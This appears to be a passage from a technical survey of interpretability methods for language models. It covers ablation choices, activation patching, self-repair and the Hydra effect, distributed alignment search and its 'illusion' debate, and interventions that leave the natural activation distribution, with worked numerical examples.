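Ablation methods can disagree without any of them being faulty, because they can define different circuits. Miller and colleagues showed this with small transformers whose weights were compiled from a known program instead of trained. One of these transformers outputs, at each position in a string, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each character, and position 3 is the same in every string. Resampling, which replaces the edge's value with one from another string, therefore doesn't change the output, and a circuit tested that way can omit the edge. Zero ablation removes the position information, so a circuit tested with it must include the edge. Three automatic search methods,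 all based on resampling, perfectly recovered the circuit that resampling defines, though they had failed to recover the one that zero ablation defines.

The compiled program is the same in both cases, but which components belong to the circuit depends on whether working out position counts as part of the task. For the two-name task, Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation if the researcher wants to include the mechanism that makes the network output a name at all, and mean ablation if the researcher only wants to know how the network selects the right name.

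Newer papers report the same sensitivity in other models. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) patches in activations from altered prompts. Switching to mean ablation reduced the accuracy of some circuits for completing code documentation to 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, but a circuit for the same task in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well single-head ablation identifies the backup heads in GPT-2 small. The method scored 0.603 with zero ablation and 0.753 with mean ablation, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

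A scientific conclusion can depend on the replacement too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) examined whether circuits work better on the band of inputs from which they came than on other bands. Under resample ablation they had a small advantage, significant in every model. Under mean ablation the advantage was not significant in any model, and under zero ablation it vanished, and even reversed in two models. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampled activations and not from real specialisation. (The check with mean ablation is less informative for the larger models, whose baseline accuracy was already close to zero.)

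### How to corrupt a prompt and score the result

Many experiments restore a component's activation instead of ablating it. The researcher corrupts the prompt so that the network no longer gives the original answer, then restores one component's original activation and measures how much this recovers that answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares corrupting the prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of the key words with swapping those words for similar ones, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in".

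Zhang and Nanda first tested where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Meng and colleagues had used noise and found the effect concentrated in the early-middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda used 145 pairs of prompts and restored five neighbouring layers at a time. They also found a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely noticeable with swapped words. Across different numbers of restored layers, it was two to five times higher with noise. They do not conclude that the noise results are illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks in another model, swapping words gave the sharper peak.

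Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the network in ways unrelated to the missing information. In GPT-2 small, the name mover heads normally give the recipient's name an average of 0.58 of their attention. When they swapped the second mention of the giver for the recipient's name, the heads behaved as usual with the two names' roles reversed. With noise, the heads gave the two names almost equal attention, 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the earlier heads that normally guide the name movers brought back the full logit difference after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. It fits the idea of spoofing well, since noise leaves the later layers with vectors that match no word.

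The results also depend on which words researchers corrupt. Corrupting the second mention of the giver revealed at most one of the three name movers, while corrupting the first mention and the recipient revealed all three with almost every technique. The two corruptions remove different information, so they reveal different parts of the circuit.

Measuring probability instead of the logit difference can also hide a component's effect. Two heads in GPT-2 small reduce the recipient's score. After a swap, the recipient's average probability was only 0.03, so restoring a head could lower it by at most 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average (here, below −0.027). One of the two heads scored −0.022 and was missed. Both heads met the criterion when measured by logit difference, which has no such floor.

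### Advice from later work

Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words where possible and measuring the logit difference. Miller and colleagues put more emphasis on matching the test to the claim. They say that a circuit made of edges should be tested by ablating edges, and that a paper should describe its procedure exactly. *MIB* fixes one counterfactual for every input in its benchmark, because changing the counterfactual changes the task. For example, if a random name replaces one of the original names in the altered sentence, the network has to prefer the recipient to a random name rather than to the giver.

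*MIB* also measures faithfulness from a baseline:

f = (m(circuit) − m(everything ablated)) / (m(full network) − m(everything ablated))

where m is the logit difference. A score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than a network with every component ablated, and 1 means that it matches the full network. The benchmark calculates f at ten circuit sizes and reports two summaries. One is the area under the curve, which rewards circuits that perform the task well. The other is the area between the curve and 1, which rewards circuits that behave like the network, including where the network does badly. This prevents a method from winning through a lucky choice of size.

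Ablation results still depend on the replacement value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) treats zero as arbitrary and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation. *Circuit Condensation* uses one kind of ablation for all its comparisons and does not claim that its circuits would work with all other activity set to zero. Both approaches are sensible, but repeating an experiment with another value is more informative because it can show that a result was an artefact of the first.

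Counterfactuals also need suitable prompts. "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of" differ only by the word "not", but it shifts every later word by one position, so patching by position would put the activation for "a" where the activation for "city" belongs. Li and Janson give this as a reason to prefer optimal ablation, which doesn't need matched prompts and so should be easier to apply to ordinary text.

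### The question optimal ablation answers

Li and Janson ask how well the network could have performed the task without the component, which may differ from what the component contributed. Suppose a head adds the same vector on every input, and that vector makes the network output some name instead of a verb. Optimal ablation can insert the same vector, leaving a performance gap of zero. This result correctly suggests that the head is irrelevant to choosing between the names, but the network still needs the head to complete the sentence. Mean ablation would also miss this contribution.

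Ignoring a head's constant output is defensible, because interpretability researchers usually want to know which components process the input, and a constant output doesn't depend on the input. For that purpose, it is a mistake to count the constant output towards the head's importance, as zero ablation routinely does. But this defence works only if papers report the result as a claim about information that varies with the input. An optimal gap of zero doesn't support the stronger claim that the head is unimportant.

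A second objection is that fitting the constant to the task may improve the altered network in ways unrelated to the original. Li and Janson concede that optimal ablation may bring out mechanisms the network did not previously use for the task. They think this is unlikely to happen often in complex tasks, because keeping many dormant mechanisms would waste the network's capacity. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small, their own test case, weaken this argument.

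The concern is greater when the method selects a whole circuit, because the search can adjust the constants and the choice of edges together. Li and Janson found circuits for the two-name task that used 1,000 of the roughly 32,500 edges in GPT-2 small. The circuits' loss was 32% lower than with counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resampling. Li and Janson take this as evidence that small circuits explain more of the network's behaviour than researchers had thought. But well-chosen constants could also be helping a small circuit do the task differently from the original network.

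One of their results favours the first explanation. Wang and colleagues built their circuit by hand after studying in detail how the heads work. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the hand-built one. Under the other methods, automatic search found circuits with fewer edges and a loss 84 to 85% lower, which would mean that the hand-built circuit was a poor account of the network. If the hand-built circuit is roughly right, the result from optimal ablation is more believable, but the evidence for that circuit came largely from other interventions.

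Li and Janson reject measuring what a network would lose if it had trained without the component, because retraining changes the rest of the network and they want to explain the one they have. The two measures can differ greatly. The third small network has an optimal gap of 1, but it would lose nothing if it were retrained without the component. A large optimal gap therefore means that the existing later layers rely on the component's value, but it does not show whether the same information is available elsewhere.

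A small optimal gap shows that the existing network can do the task with a constant in the component's place. The original network may still have been using the component if other heads made up for its loss.

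## Why do other components seem to take over after an ablation?

When a researcher ablates an attention head, the later components apply the same functions as before to a different input, so their outputs may change too. If those changes raise the score that the ablation lowered, the measured drop understates what the head was adding. Researchers call this self-repair, but the weights stay frozen throughout, so the network doesn't relearn anything the way a brain might after an injury.

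### Direct, total and compensatory effects

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, separate what an ablation does by itself from what follows in later layers. Let Y be the score of the answer, Z the component, z′ its replacement value, and m the values that all other components had in the original run. Then

total effect = Y(do(Z = z′)) − Y

direct effect = Y(do(Z = z′, M = m)) − Y

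An ordinary ablation measures the total effect, because the later layers' outputs can change in response. To measure the direct effect, the researcher holds every other component at its original output, so only the ablated component's own addition to the residual stream changes. The compensatory effect is the combined change in what the later components add to the score. Ignoring normalisation, the total effect is the sum of the direct and compensatory effects.

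Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give an example. A head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token. They replace its output with one from unrelated text, which adds roughly nothing, so the direct effect of the ablation is −0.5. But the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is the total effect minus the direct effect, −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. (They call the 0.2 a "logit difference", meaning the change in one token's logit between two runs, not the gap between two names.)

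At least two mechanisms could produce these numbers. A later component may already have been cancelling part of the head's contribution, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. It stops when the ablation leaves nothing to cancel. Alternatively, a later component that had been contributing nothing may start to promote the answer, acting as a backup.

| | Head | Later component | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
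| Erasure, original network | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Erasure, head ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup, original network | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Backup, head ablated | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The score drops by 0.2 in both cases, but they support different claims about the original network. With erasure, the head's net contribution was 0.2, and the ablation measured it correctly. With a backup, the head contributed the full 0.5 in the original network, and the ablation missed more than half of it. Measuring the later component's contribution in the original network can distinguish the two cases.

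### From backup heads to the Hydra effect

The first well-known case was the backup name mover heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so might encourage spare capacity. *Copy Suppression* later traced part of the effect to a head that lowers the score of whatever token the network is about to predict. This head lowers the score less when the name movers are not promoting a name.

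McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays. On each prompt, they resample-ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time and measured the change in the logit of the model's top answer. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because an ablation can also disrupt later layers.

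"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" gives an example in which attention layer 20 promoted the answer more strongly after attention layer 18 was ablated. The effect is named after the monster that grew new heads. Late MLP layers, which had been lowering the top answer's score, also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. Compensation there was also fairly predictable from the ablated layer's direct effect. At layer 23 of 32, a straight-line fit accounted for 92% of the variance.

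At that layer, however, almost all of the compensation came from the MLP layers, so the most regular self-repair in the study was the MLP layers erasing less. Increased contributions from other attention layers mattered more when the ablation was earlier in the network. McGrath and colleagues say they disproved the dropout explanation, but they showed only that self-repair can arise without dropout. Dropout may still have contributed to it in GPT-2 small.

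### Self-repair on ordinary text

Both studies used narrow tasks, and McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text, in several models with up to 7 billion weights. Their main comparison used the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair in every model, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, self-repair exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

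Part of it did not come from later heads or MLP layers at all. Before a transformer computes its logits, a normalisation step called LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a number S, which is proportional to the length of the vector. Ablating a head often shortens the vector, and dividing by a smaller number S′ then enlarges everything that remains. If no other component responds, the change in the logit is

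Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

where logit is the original score and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the original logit is 12, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 12 = 0.24 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.27 instead of 0.5, so a 2% rescaling has produced 0.23 of self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda checked this on a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, where no other component follows that head. The ratio S/S′ was above 1 on 90.66% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. They estimate that, across many layers, LayerNorm offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. This figure is rough because they calculated the share for each token and capped it between 0 and 100% to limit extreme values. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe it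 as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

Another part of the self-repair came from individual neurons in the MLP layers. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head in Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron in the final MLP layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Many of these neurons had been counteracting the prediction in the original network, which again suggests erasure. But different neurons responded on different prompts, and many others changed slightly in ways that largely cancelled out. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation.

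Rushing and Nanda speculate that backups may exist because many heads can do the same job, and each responds to a signal in the residual stream that the job still needs doing. When they fed the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, the backups began copying names. Adding some heads' own output to their input also reduces their contribution, as one would expect if that output signals that the job is done. However, heads that attend to the previous token do not seem to have backups, although Rushing and Nanda call this evidence anecdotal.

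### Ablation as a dose

In the October 2026 preprint *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue that self-repair has a single explanation. They propose that the later components were already responding to the ablated component in the original network, and that an ablation only changes the size of the signal they respond to. Testing this requires varying the signal gradually, because a single ablation cannot distinguish a component that responds steadily from one that switches on.

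Four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights classified short statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. The outcome was the verdict margin, which is the average logit of the right answer's tokens ("true", "True" and so on) minus that of the wrong answer's. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, called the core, strongly affected the verdict. Setting the core to its values on the partner statement cut the margin by 53 to 57%.

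Let a(x) be a core neuron's activation on a statement and a(x′) its activation on the partner. The midpoint is m = (a(x) + a(x′))/2 and the contrast is Δ = a(x′) − a(x). The dose λ sets the neuron to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

Suppose the neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Then m = 3, Δ = −4 and a(λ) = 3 + 2λ. A dose of +1 gives 5, the original value. A dose of 0 gives 3, which favours neither answer, and a dose of −1 gives 1, the value for the false statement.

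Any replacement value v corresponds to a dose of λ = 2(m − v)/Δ. Zero ablation of this neuron is therefore a dose of 2(3 − 0)/(−4) = −1.5 on the true statement. This reverses the neuron's signal instead of removing it, and the reversed signal is stronger than the one a real false statement would produce. On the false statement Δ is +4, so zero ablation is a dose of +1.5 and strengthens the correct signal. Mean ablation gives an average dose near 0 if the dataset has equal numbers of true and false statements, but the dose can be large for a pair with a small contrast. Resampling from the same task gives a dose near +1 if the donor statement has the same truth value and near −1 if it has the opposite one.

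As the preprint acknowledges, rewriting ablations as doses is only a change of variable. Its empirical claim is about how a later unit r, usually a single neuron, responds to the dose. Measuring that takes one intervention inside another:

1. On the original statement, set the core to dose λ and record the verdict margin.
2. On the partner statement, set the core equally far from the midpoint on the other side, and record the activation of r.
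3. Return to the original statement with the core still at dose λ, insert the recorded activation of r, and record the margin again.

The contribution of r is the first margin minus the second. It is positive if r was supporting the right answer and negative if r was opposing it. The core has the same dose in both margins, so any difference between them comes from changing r. Ahmad and colleagues propose that this contribution follows a straight line:

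E(λ) = own + γλ

Here own is what r contributes when the core favours neither answer, and γ is how much that contribution changes per unit of dose. own is fitted separately for true and false statements, with one γ for both. A unit with a negative γ is a counterweight, which works against the core, and a unit with a positive γ is a relay, which passes on the core's signal.

One neuron in the Qwen model has an own value of about −1.78 on true statements and a γ of −1.16. On the fitted line, its contribution is −2.94 in the original network, −1.78 when the core is neutral, and −0.62 when the core is fully reversed. Neutralising the core raises the neuron's contribution by 1.16, which would count as self-repair even though the neuron still pushes against the right answer.

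### How well the line fits

According to the abstract, 68 of 81 later units follow this law. Units were counted if their γ differed reliably from zero, which shows that they respond to the core but not that their response is linear. Of the 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The other 13 units are unresolved because they may have slopes too small to detect.

A better test of straightness uses doses left out of the fit. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then predicted the contributions at +½ and −½. The held-out R², the share of variation that the lines predicted, ranged from 0.65 in Mistral to 0.91 in Llama. But these doses lie between the fitted ones, so a line might predict them well even if the response were a smooth curve. A quadratic curve through the same three points had about one-sixth of the line's squared error. The response is smooth and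 roughly straight, with some real curvature, as Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint's appendix.

The weights separately suggest that the connection exists before anyone intervenes. Later units whose input weights aligned more closely with the core neuron's output tended to have larger slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. However, the alignment does not predict whether a unit is a counterweight or a relay, and it correlates with a unit's contribution in the original network about as well as with γ.

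Ahmad and colleagues also tried the method on the two-name task in GPT-2 small. They varied the dose of two name mover heads together and measured ten heads in later layers. Seven had a reliable slope and a roughly linear response, and all seven slopes were negative. Five of these were backup name movers. The head studied in *Copy Suppression* had a slope of −0.89, about seven times as steep as the next steepest.

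According to the preprint, the reported backup was a weakening of opposition that was already present. This explanation fits the copy-suppression head well, but the negative slopes support it less strongly for the backup heads. A negative γ means that a head contributes more to the right name as the name movers contribute less, which is also what a backup would do. The shape of the response is more informative, because a dormant backup should stay flat until the signal falls far enough. The heads' responses are roughly linear, which is evidence against a sharp threshold but not against a backup that comes in gradually.

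The main experiments also cover just one true/false task, measured at a single token. Ahmad and colleagues chose the later units because their weights promote or suppress readable words such as "true" and "fake". Less legible units might behave differently, so the ratio of counterweights to relays is weak evidence about the rest of the network. The law applies only for |λ| ≤ 1, the range between the activations of the two partner statements, and the responses level off beyond it. Many units changed from opposing the right answer to supporting it only at these larger doses, where Ahmad and colleagues do not claim that the linear relationship holds.

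They also did not measure how much of the total self-repair these units account for. They acknowledge that their results do not rule out that a component with almost no response in the original network could switch on under ablation. A steady response explains some cases well, but the claim that it is the only mechanism behind self-repair goes beyond the evidence.

### Two estimates of the share due to normalisation

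Ahmad and colleagues report that normalisation explains at most 4.5% of the change in a later unit's contribution. This figure and the earlier estimate of around 30% measure different things, so they need not conflict.

Rushing and Nanda measured the share of an ablated head's direct effect that was offset by rescaling the whole residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues measured the share of the change in one later unit's contribution that came from rescaling. In the earlier example, a 2% rescaling added 0.24 to a logit of 12. The same rescaling moves a unit's contribution from −0.1 to −0.102, a change of only 0.002. Normalisation can therefore change the final score substantially while barely changing any single unit's contribution.

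The interventions also differ. Ablating a head tends to reduce the norm of the residual stream, whereas swapping in the partner's activation may not, and a large enough dose increases it. The 4.5% comes from three units, each in a different model, at a dose of −7, far outside the range in which the law applies. Ahmad and colleagues say their check does not transfer to deletions. The check supports their claim that the units' changed contributions are not an artefact of rescaling, but it does not refute the earlier estimate.

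### When a small effect does not mean an unimportant component

Because of self-repair, a small change after ablating a head is weak evidence that the head does little. The ablation shows only that the network can produce nearly the same score without the head on the inputs tested. McGrath and colleagues warn that important components may be the most likely to be misjudged this way, because they may be better protected against ablation.

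Rushing and Nanda are less worried about searches for circuits, which only need to decide whether each component belongs. A few components usually have far larger effects than the rest, so they should still stand out even if self-repair hides much of their effect. This is reassuring for the largest components as long as self-repair is incomplete, but less so for borderline ones. On a narrow task, the repair can be complete or even excessive. Ablating all three name mover heads lowered the logit difference by only 5%, so a researcher who relied on that figure would have discarded the heads that normally supply the answer.

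One safeguard is to report the direct effect alongside the total effect, since a large gap between them reveals the compensation. The direct effect alone is not enough, because early layers work through the layers after them. McGrath and colleagues found that these early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect.

Researchers can also prevent the compensation by holding later components at their original outputs. Path patching does this selectively, changing the signal along a chosen route while keeping other routes as they were. Rushing and Nanda recommend using path patching, freezing the LayerNorm scale, and avoiding zero ablation, which tends to change that scale most. Path patching measures only the component's effect along the chosen route.

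To test whether a network needs a *function*, such as copying a name, the researcher has to ablate the backups too. When two heads can each perform the whole function, ablating one may have no effect and ablating both may have a large effect. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 triples. An approach that needs fewer tests is to ablate the main heads, see which later heads' contributions rise, and ablate those heads as well. The researcher should also check what the added heads were doing in the original network, because a head that was lowering the answer's score isn't a backup, and ablating it may raise the score.

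## Can an intervention give the right answer through the wrong mechanism?

Self-repair can make an important component look unimportant. Researchers can also make the opposite error, when an intervention changes the answer as they predicted but works through a part of the network that plays no role in the original network's answer. The risk grows when they patch single directions instead of whole components, because there are far more directions than components to choose from.

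### Patching one direction

A head or MLP layer can carry several kinds of information at once. Many researchers think that each kind lies along its own direction in the activation, which need not match any single neuron. Subspace patching replaces only the part of an activation that lies along one or a few chosen directions. Let h be the activation on the current prompt, h′ the activation on another prompt (the source), and v a vector of length 1. The patched activation is

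ĥ = h + (v·h′ − v·h)v

If h = (2, 1), h′ = (6, 3) and v = (0.6, 0.8), then v·h = 2 and v·h′ = 6, so ĥ = (2, 1) + 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.4, 4.2). The second neuron's value is now 4.2, although it was 1 on one prompt and 3 on the other. When v doesn't lie along a single neuron's axis, a difference in one neuron's value between the prompts can change another neuron's value.

Researchers rarely know v in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns it from examples. For the task with two names, the procedure runs as follows:

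1. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small program. The program might first work out whether the giver's name came first or second, then output the other name.
2. The researcher picks a location in the network and uses an invertible matrix W to turn the activation there into z = Wh. The first coordinate of z (or the first few) is supposed to hold the variable, here the position of the giver's name.
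3. For each pair of prompts, the researcher copies that coordinate from the source and converts the result back: ĥ = W⁻¹[(I − D)Wh + DWh′]. D is a matrix with ones on the diagonal for the copied coordinates and zeros everywhere else.
4. The network finishes its run from ĥ. Gradient descent adjusts W so that the network becomes more likely to give the answer that the program gives when its variable takes the source's value. The network's own weights stay frozen.
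5. The researcher tests W on new pairs and reports the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which the network gives the program's answer.

If W is a rotation and the variable has one coordinate, step 3 is the same as the formula above. Step 4 rewards any direction that changes the answer in the right way, whether or not the original network uses that direction.

### Two directions that do nothing alone

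Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how an intervention can give the right answer through the wrong mechanism. Their example is a network with one input x, three hidden units and one output. The hidden activation is (x, 0, x) and the output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x. The network copies its input, apparently through the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but has an output weight of zero, so they call it disconnected. The second has a large output weight but is zero on every input, so they call it dormant.

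Suppose the input is 1 and the source input is 5. A successful patch should change the output from 1 to 5.

| Direction patched | Hidden activation after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last direction combines the disconnected unit with the dormant one. The disconnected unit has different values on the two inputs, and patching along this slanted direction transfers part of that difference to the dormant unit, which then changes the output. This patch is as good as patching the third unit when judged by the output alone.

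Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from zero) pass on the position of the giver's name, and the name mover heads use it to attend to the other name. MLP layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributed little, so finding a position signal there would be suspicious. Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on this MLP layer's hidden activation and on the residual stream after layer 8, patching between prompts that differed only in the order of the names. A successful patch makes GPT-2 prefer the giver.

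| Patch | Average fall in logit difference (%) | Answers changed to the giver (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8 | 0.0 |
| Direction found in the MLP activation | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |

A fall of 100% means the model no longer prefers either name, and a negative fall means the patch strengthened the right answer. Replacing the whole MLP activation therefore strengthened the right answer slightly, but replacing one direction within that activation removed almost half the logit difference. On a prompt with the average difference of 3.5, that would reduce the odds in favour of the recipient from about 33 to 1 to about 6.5 to 1.

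The hidden activation has 3,072 dimensions and the layer's output has 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation have no effect on the output. Part of the direction that DAS found lies in these dimensions. That part has no effect by itself, but removing it from the direction eliminated most of the patch's effect, as we would expect from the small network.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the MLP layer might instead contain two directions that both carry the position signal and normally cancel out, with the patch disturbing only one of them. They find this implausible because their results suggest that such a direction exists in almost every MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream. On this interpretation, all those layers would have to carry the signal and cancel it.

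### The reply from the method's developers

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Their deepest objection is that the small network has no privileged set of directions. Measured along (1, 1, 0)/√2, (1, −1, 0)/√2 and the third unit, the same network computes x − x + x. The supposedly illusory patch replaces the first x, and patching the third unit replaces the last. Both give x′, and nothing in the arithmetic makes one of them the real mechanism. On this view, DAS reveals something about how the network represents its input. Makelov and colleagues concede the point for their small network, but reply that the same change of directions in GPT-2 would require mixing activations from different components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream.

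Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for illusions rejects good directions. The test removes the part of a direction that the output weights map to zero and checks whether the effect survives. For the third unit, this leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, a fifth of the full effect, so the third unit would count as illusory too.

The small figure comes from using a vector shorter than 1. Rescaled to length 1, the vector is (0, 2, 1)/√5, which gives a patched activation of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, the full effect. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but here it removes it. The test still has a different problem. Removing the part of (1, 1, 0)/√2 that doesn't affect the output, then rescaling, leaves the same vector, so that direction also passes. With only one output,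 the weights respond to only one direction, and the test cannot distinguish the two patches. GPT-2's MLP layer has 768 outputs, so the test is more informative there.

Wu and colleagues also make a more practical objection, that a fall in logit difference can look large when behaviour hardly changes. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, and the wrong name has the remaining probability, the logit difference falls by about half. They prefer interchange accuracy, and regard a score of 4.2% as a failure to find anything. Their own studies often reach much higher values, including about 85% for a reasoning task in the language model Alpaca. But their example starts with the two names almost equally likely, whereas GPT-2 starts with one name much more likely than the other. Makelov and colleagues also note that several components in this circuit contribute to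 the answer. A component that accounts for half of the logit difference matters even if it cannot change the answer alone.

The reply is strongest on factual recall, where Makelov and colleagues reported the same illusion. According to Wu and colleagues, that experiment trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Gradient descent could then find a direction that just produces the stored answer, and there is no reason to expect that direction to work for other facts. This is ordinary overfitting, which a test on new facts would reveal.

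The teams largely agree about GPT-2. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, interchange accuracy reached 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 but only 4% in the MLP activation, and they found no sign of the position variable in the MLP's output. Accuracy was about 11% before layer 8 and 48% in the output of its attention heads, so most of the signal seems to come from attention. DAS scored 0% on any single head and below 20% on the two most important heads together, which suggests that the heads carry the position jointly.

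Requiring high interchange accuracy would have stopped a researcher from mistaking MLP layer 8 for the carrier of the signal. But this safeguard would not be reliable in general if a hidden pathway could also produce high accuracy.

### Why patches leave the natural distribution

The dormant unit is always zero on real inputs, so any patch that activates it moves the network's activations outside their natural distribution. Patching individual neurons can have the same effect, as in the earlier disc example. Grant and colleagues prove the general result by copying in one neuron's value at a time.

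Here, a set of activations is closed if copying any coordinates from one member into another always gives a member of the set. If the natural activations form a closed set, they include every combination of values that the neurons take separately. We can build any such combination by starting with an activation that has the right value for neuron 1, copying in neuron 2's value from an activation that has the right one, and so on for the remaining neurons. Every step stays inside the set. If the set is also convex, meaning that it contains every point on the line between any two members, it must be a box aligned with the axes.

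Real neurons are often correlated, so their natural activations don't form such a box. Suppose two neurons are always equal, with natural activations running from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Patching the second neuron's value from (0, 0) into (1, 1) produces (1, 0), which never occurs naturally. The proof shows that some patch leaves the natural set, but not that most patches do, or that they land far outside it.

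Grant and colleagues found that three methods produce activations outside the natural distribution in practice. One adds the difference between the average activations of two classes. Another passes the activation through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rebuilds it from a few learned features. The third is a version of DAS that also learns how many coordinates the variable needs. In language models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the team compared natural and altered activations by earth mover's distance, roughly the average distance one set of points would have to move to match the other. They stress that leaving the natural distribution does not by itself invalidate the methods.

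### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if it does not undermine the researcher's claim, as when the next layer's weights turn an added vector into zero. They extend that example to the behavioural null space, the set of changes v for which

ψ(x + v) = ψ(x)

for every x in some set of activations, where ψ is the computation that follows. Suppose the later layers use only the sign of a coordinate b, and b is normally about 3 when another coordinate a is high and about 1 when a is low. Patching b = 1 into a state with a high a creates a combination that the network never produces, but the sign of b is still positive and the output does not change. A claim about which coordinates affect the output survives this.

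Divergence is pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output under an intervention. The answer can then support a hypothesis about the original network for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that has four inputs and three hidden units. Writing relu(t) for t if t is positive and 0 otherwise, the units are

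u₁ = relu(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = relu(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = relu(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is u₁ + u₂ + u₃, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations, which average (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for class A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for class B. The intervention adds the difference between these averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each class B activation.

| State | Activation | u₁, u₂, u₃ | Score |
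|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, altered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, altered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Both altered activations count as class A, so the intervention succeeds every time when judged by its outputs. But in case 1, the whole score comes from u₃, which is zero for all four natural activations, so the intervention is clearly using a hidden pathway.

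Case 2 is different, although the paper draws the same conclusion for both cases. The score comes from u₁, which class A does use, and the three hidden units have the same values as for the natural activation (1, 0, 1, 0). The unnatural step is earlier, in how the inputs activate u₁. The first two inputs only bring u₁ up to its threshold (0.375 + 0.125 − 0.5 = 0), and the fourth input, which is always zero in class A, supplies the remaining 0.25. A claim that u₁ contributes to class A would be correct here, but a claim about which inputs activate it would be wrong.

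Grant and colleagues suggest checking such results by projecting the altered activation onto the convex hull of class A, which contains all weighted averages of its natural activations. With two natural activations, the hull is the line segment between them. Both altered activations project onto the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three units are zero and the effect disappears. Grant and colleagues take this as confirmation that divergence caused the effect.

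But this midpoint is the average of two natural class A activations, and the network does not classify it as class A. The score is zero there and positive everywhere else on the segment. At (0.6, 0.4, 1, 0), for example, u₁ is 0.05. The intervention happens to project onto the midpoint, so losing the effect there is weak evidence about where the effect came from. An average of natural activations may not be natural itself, and a network can treat it quite differently.

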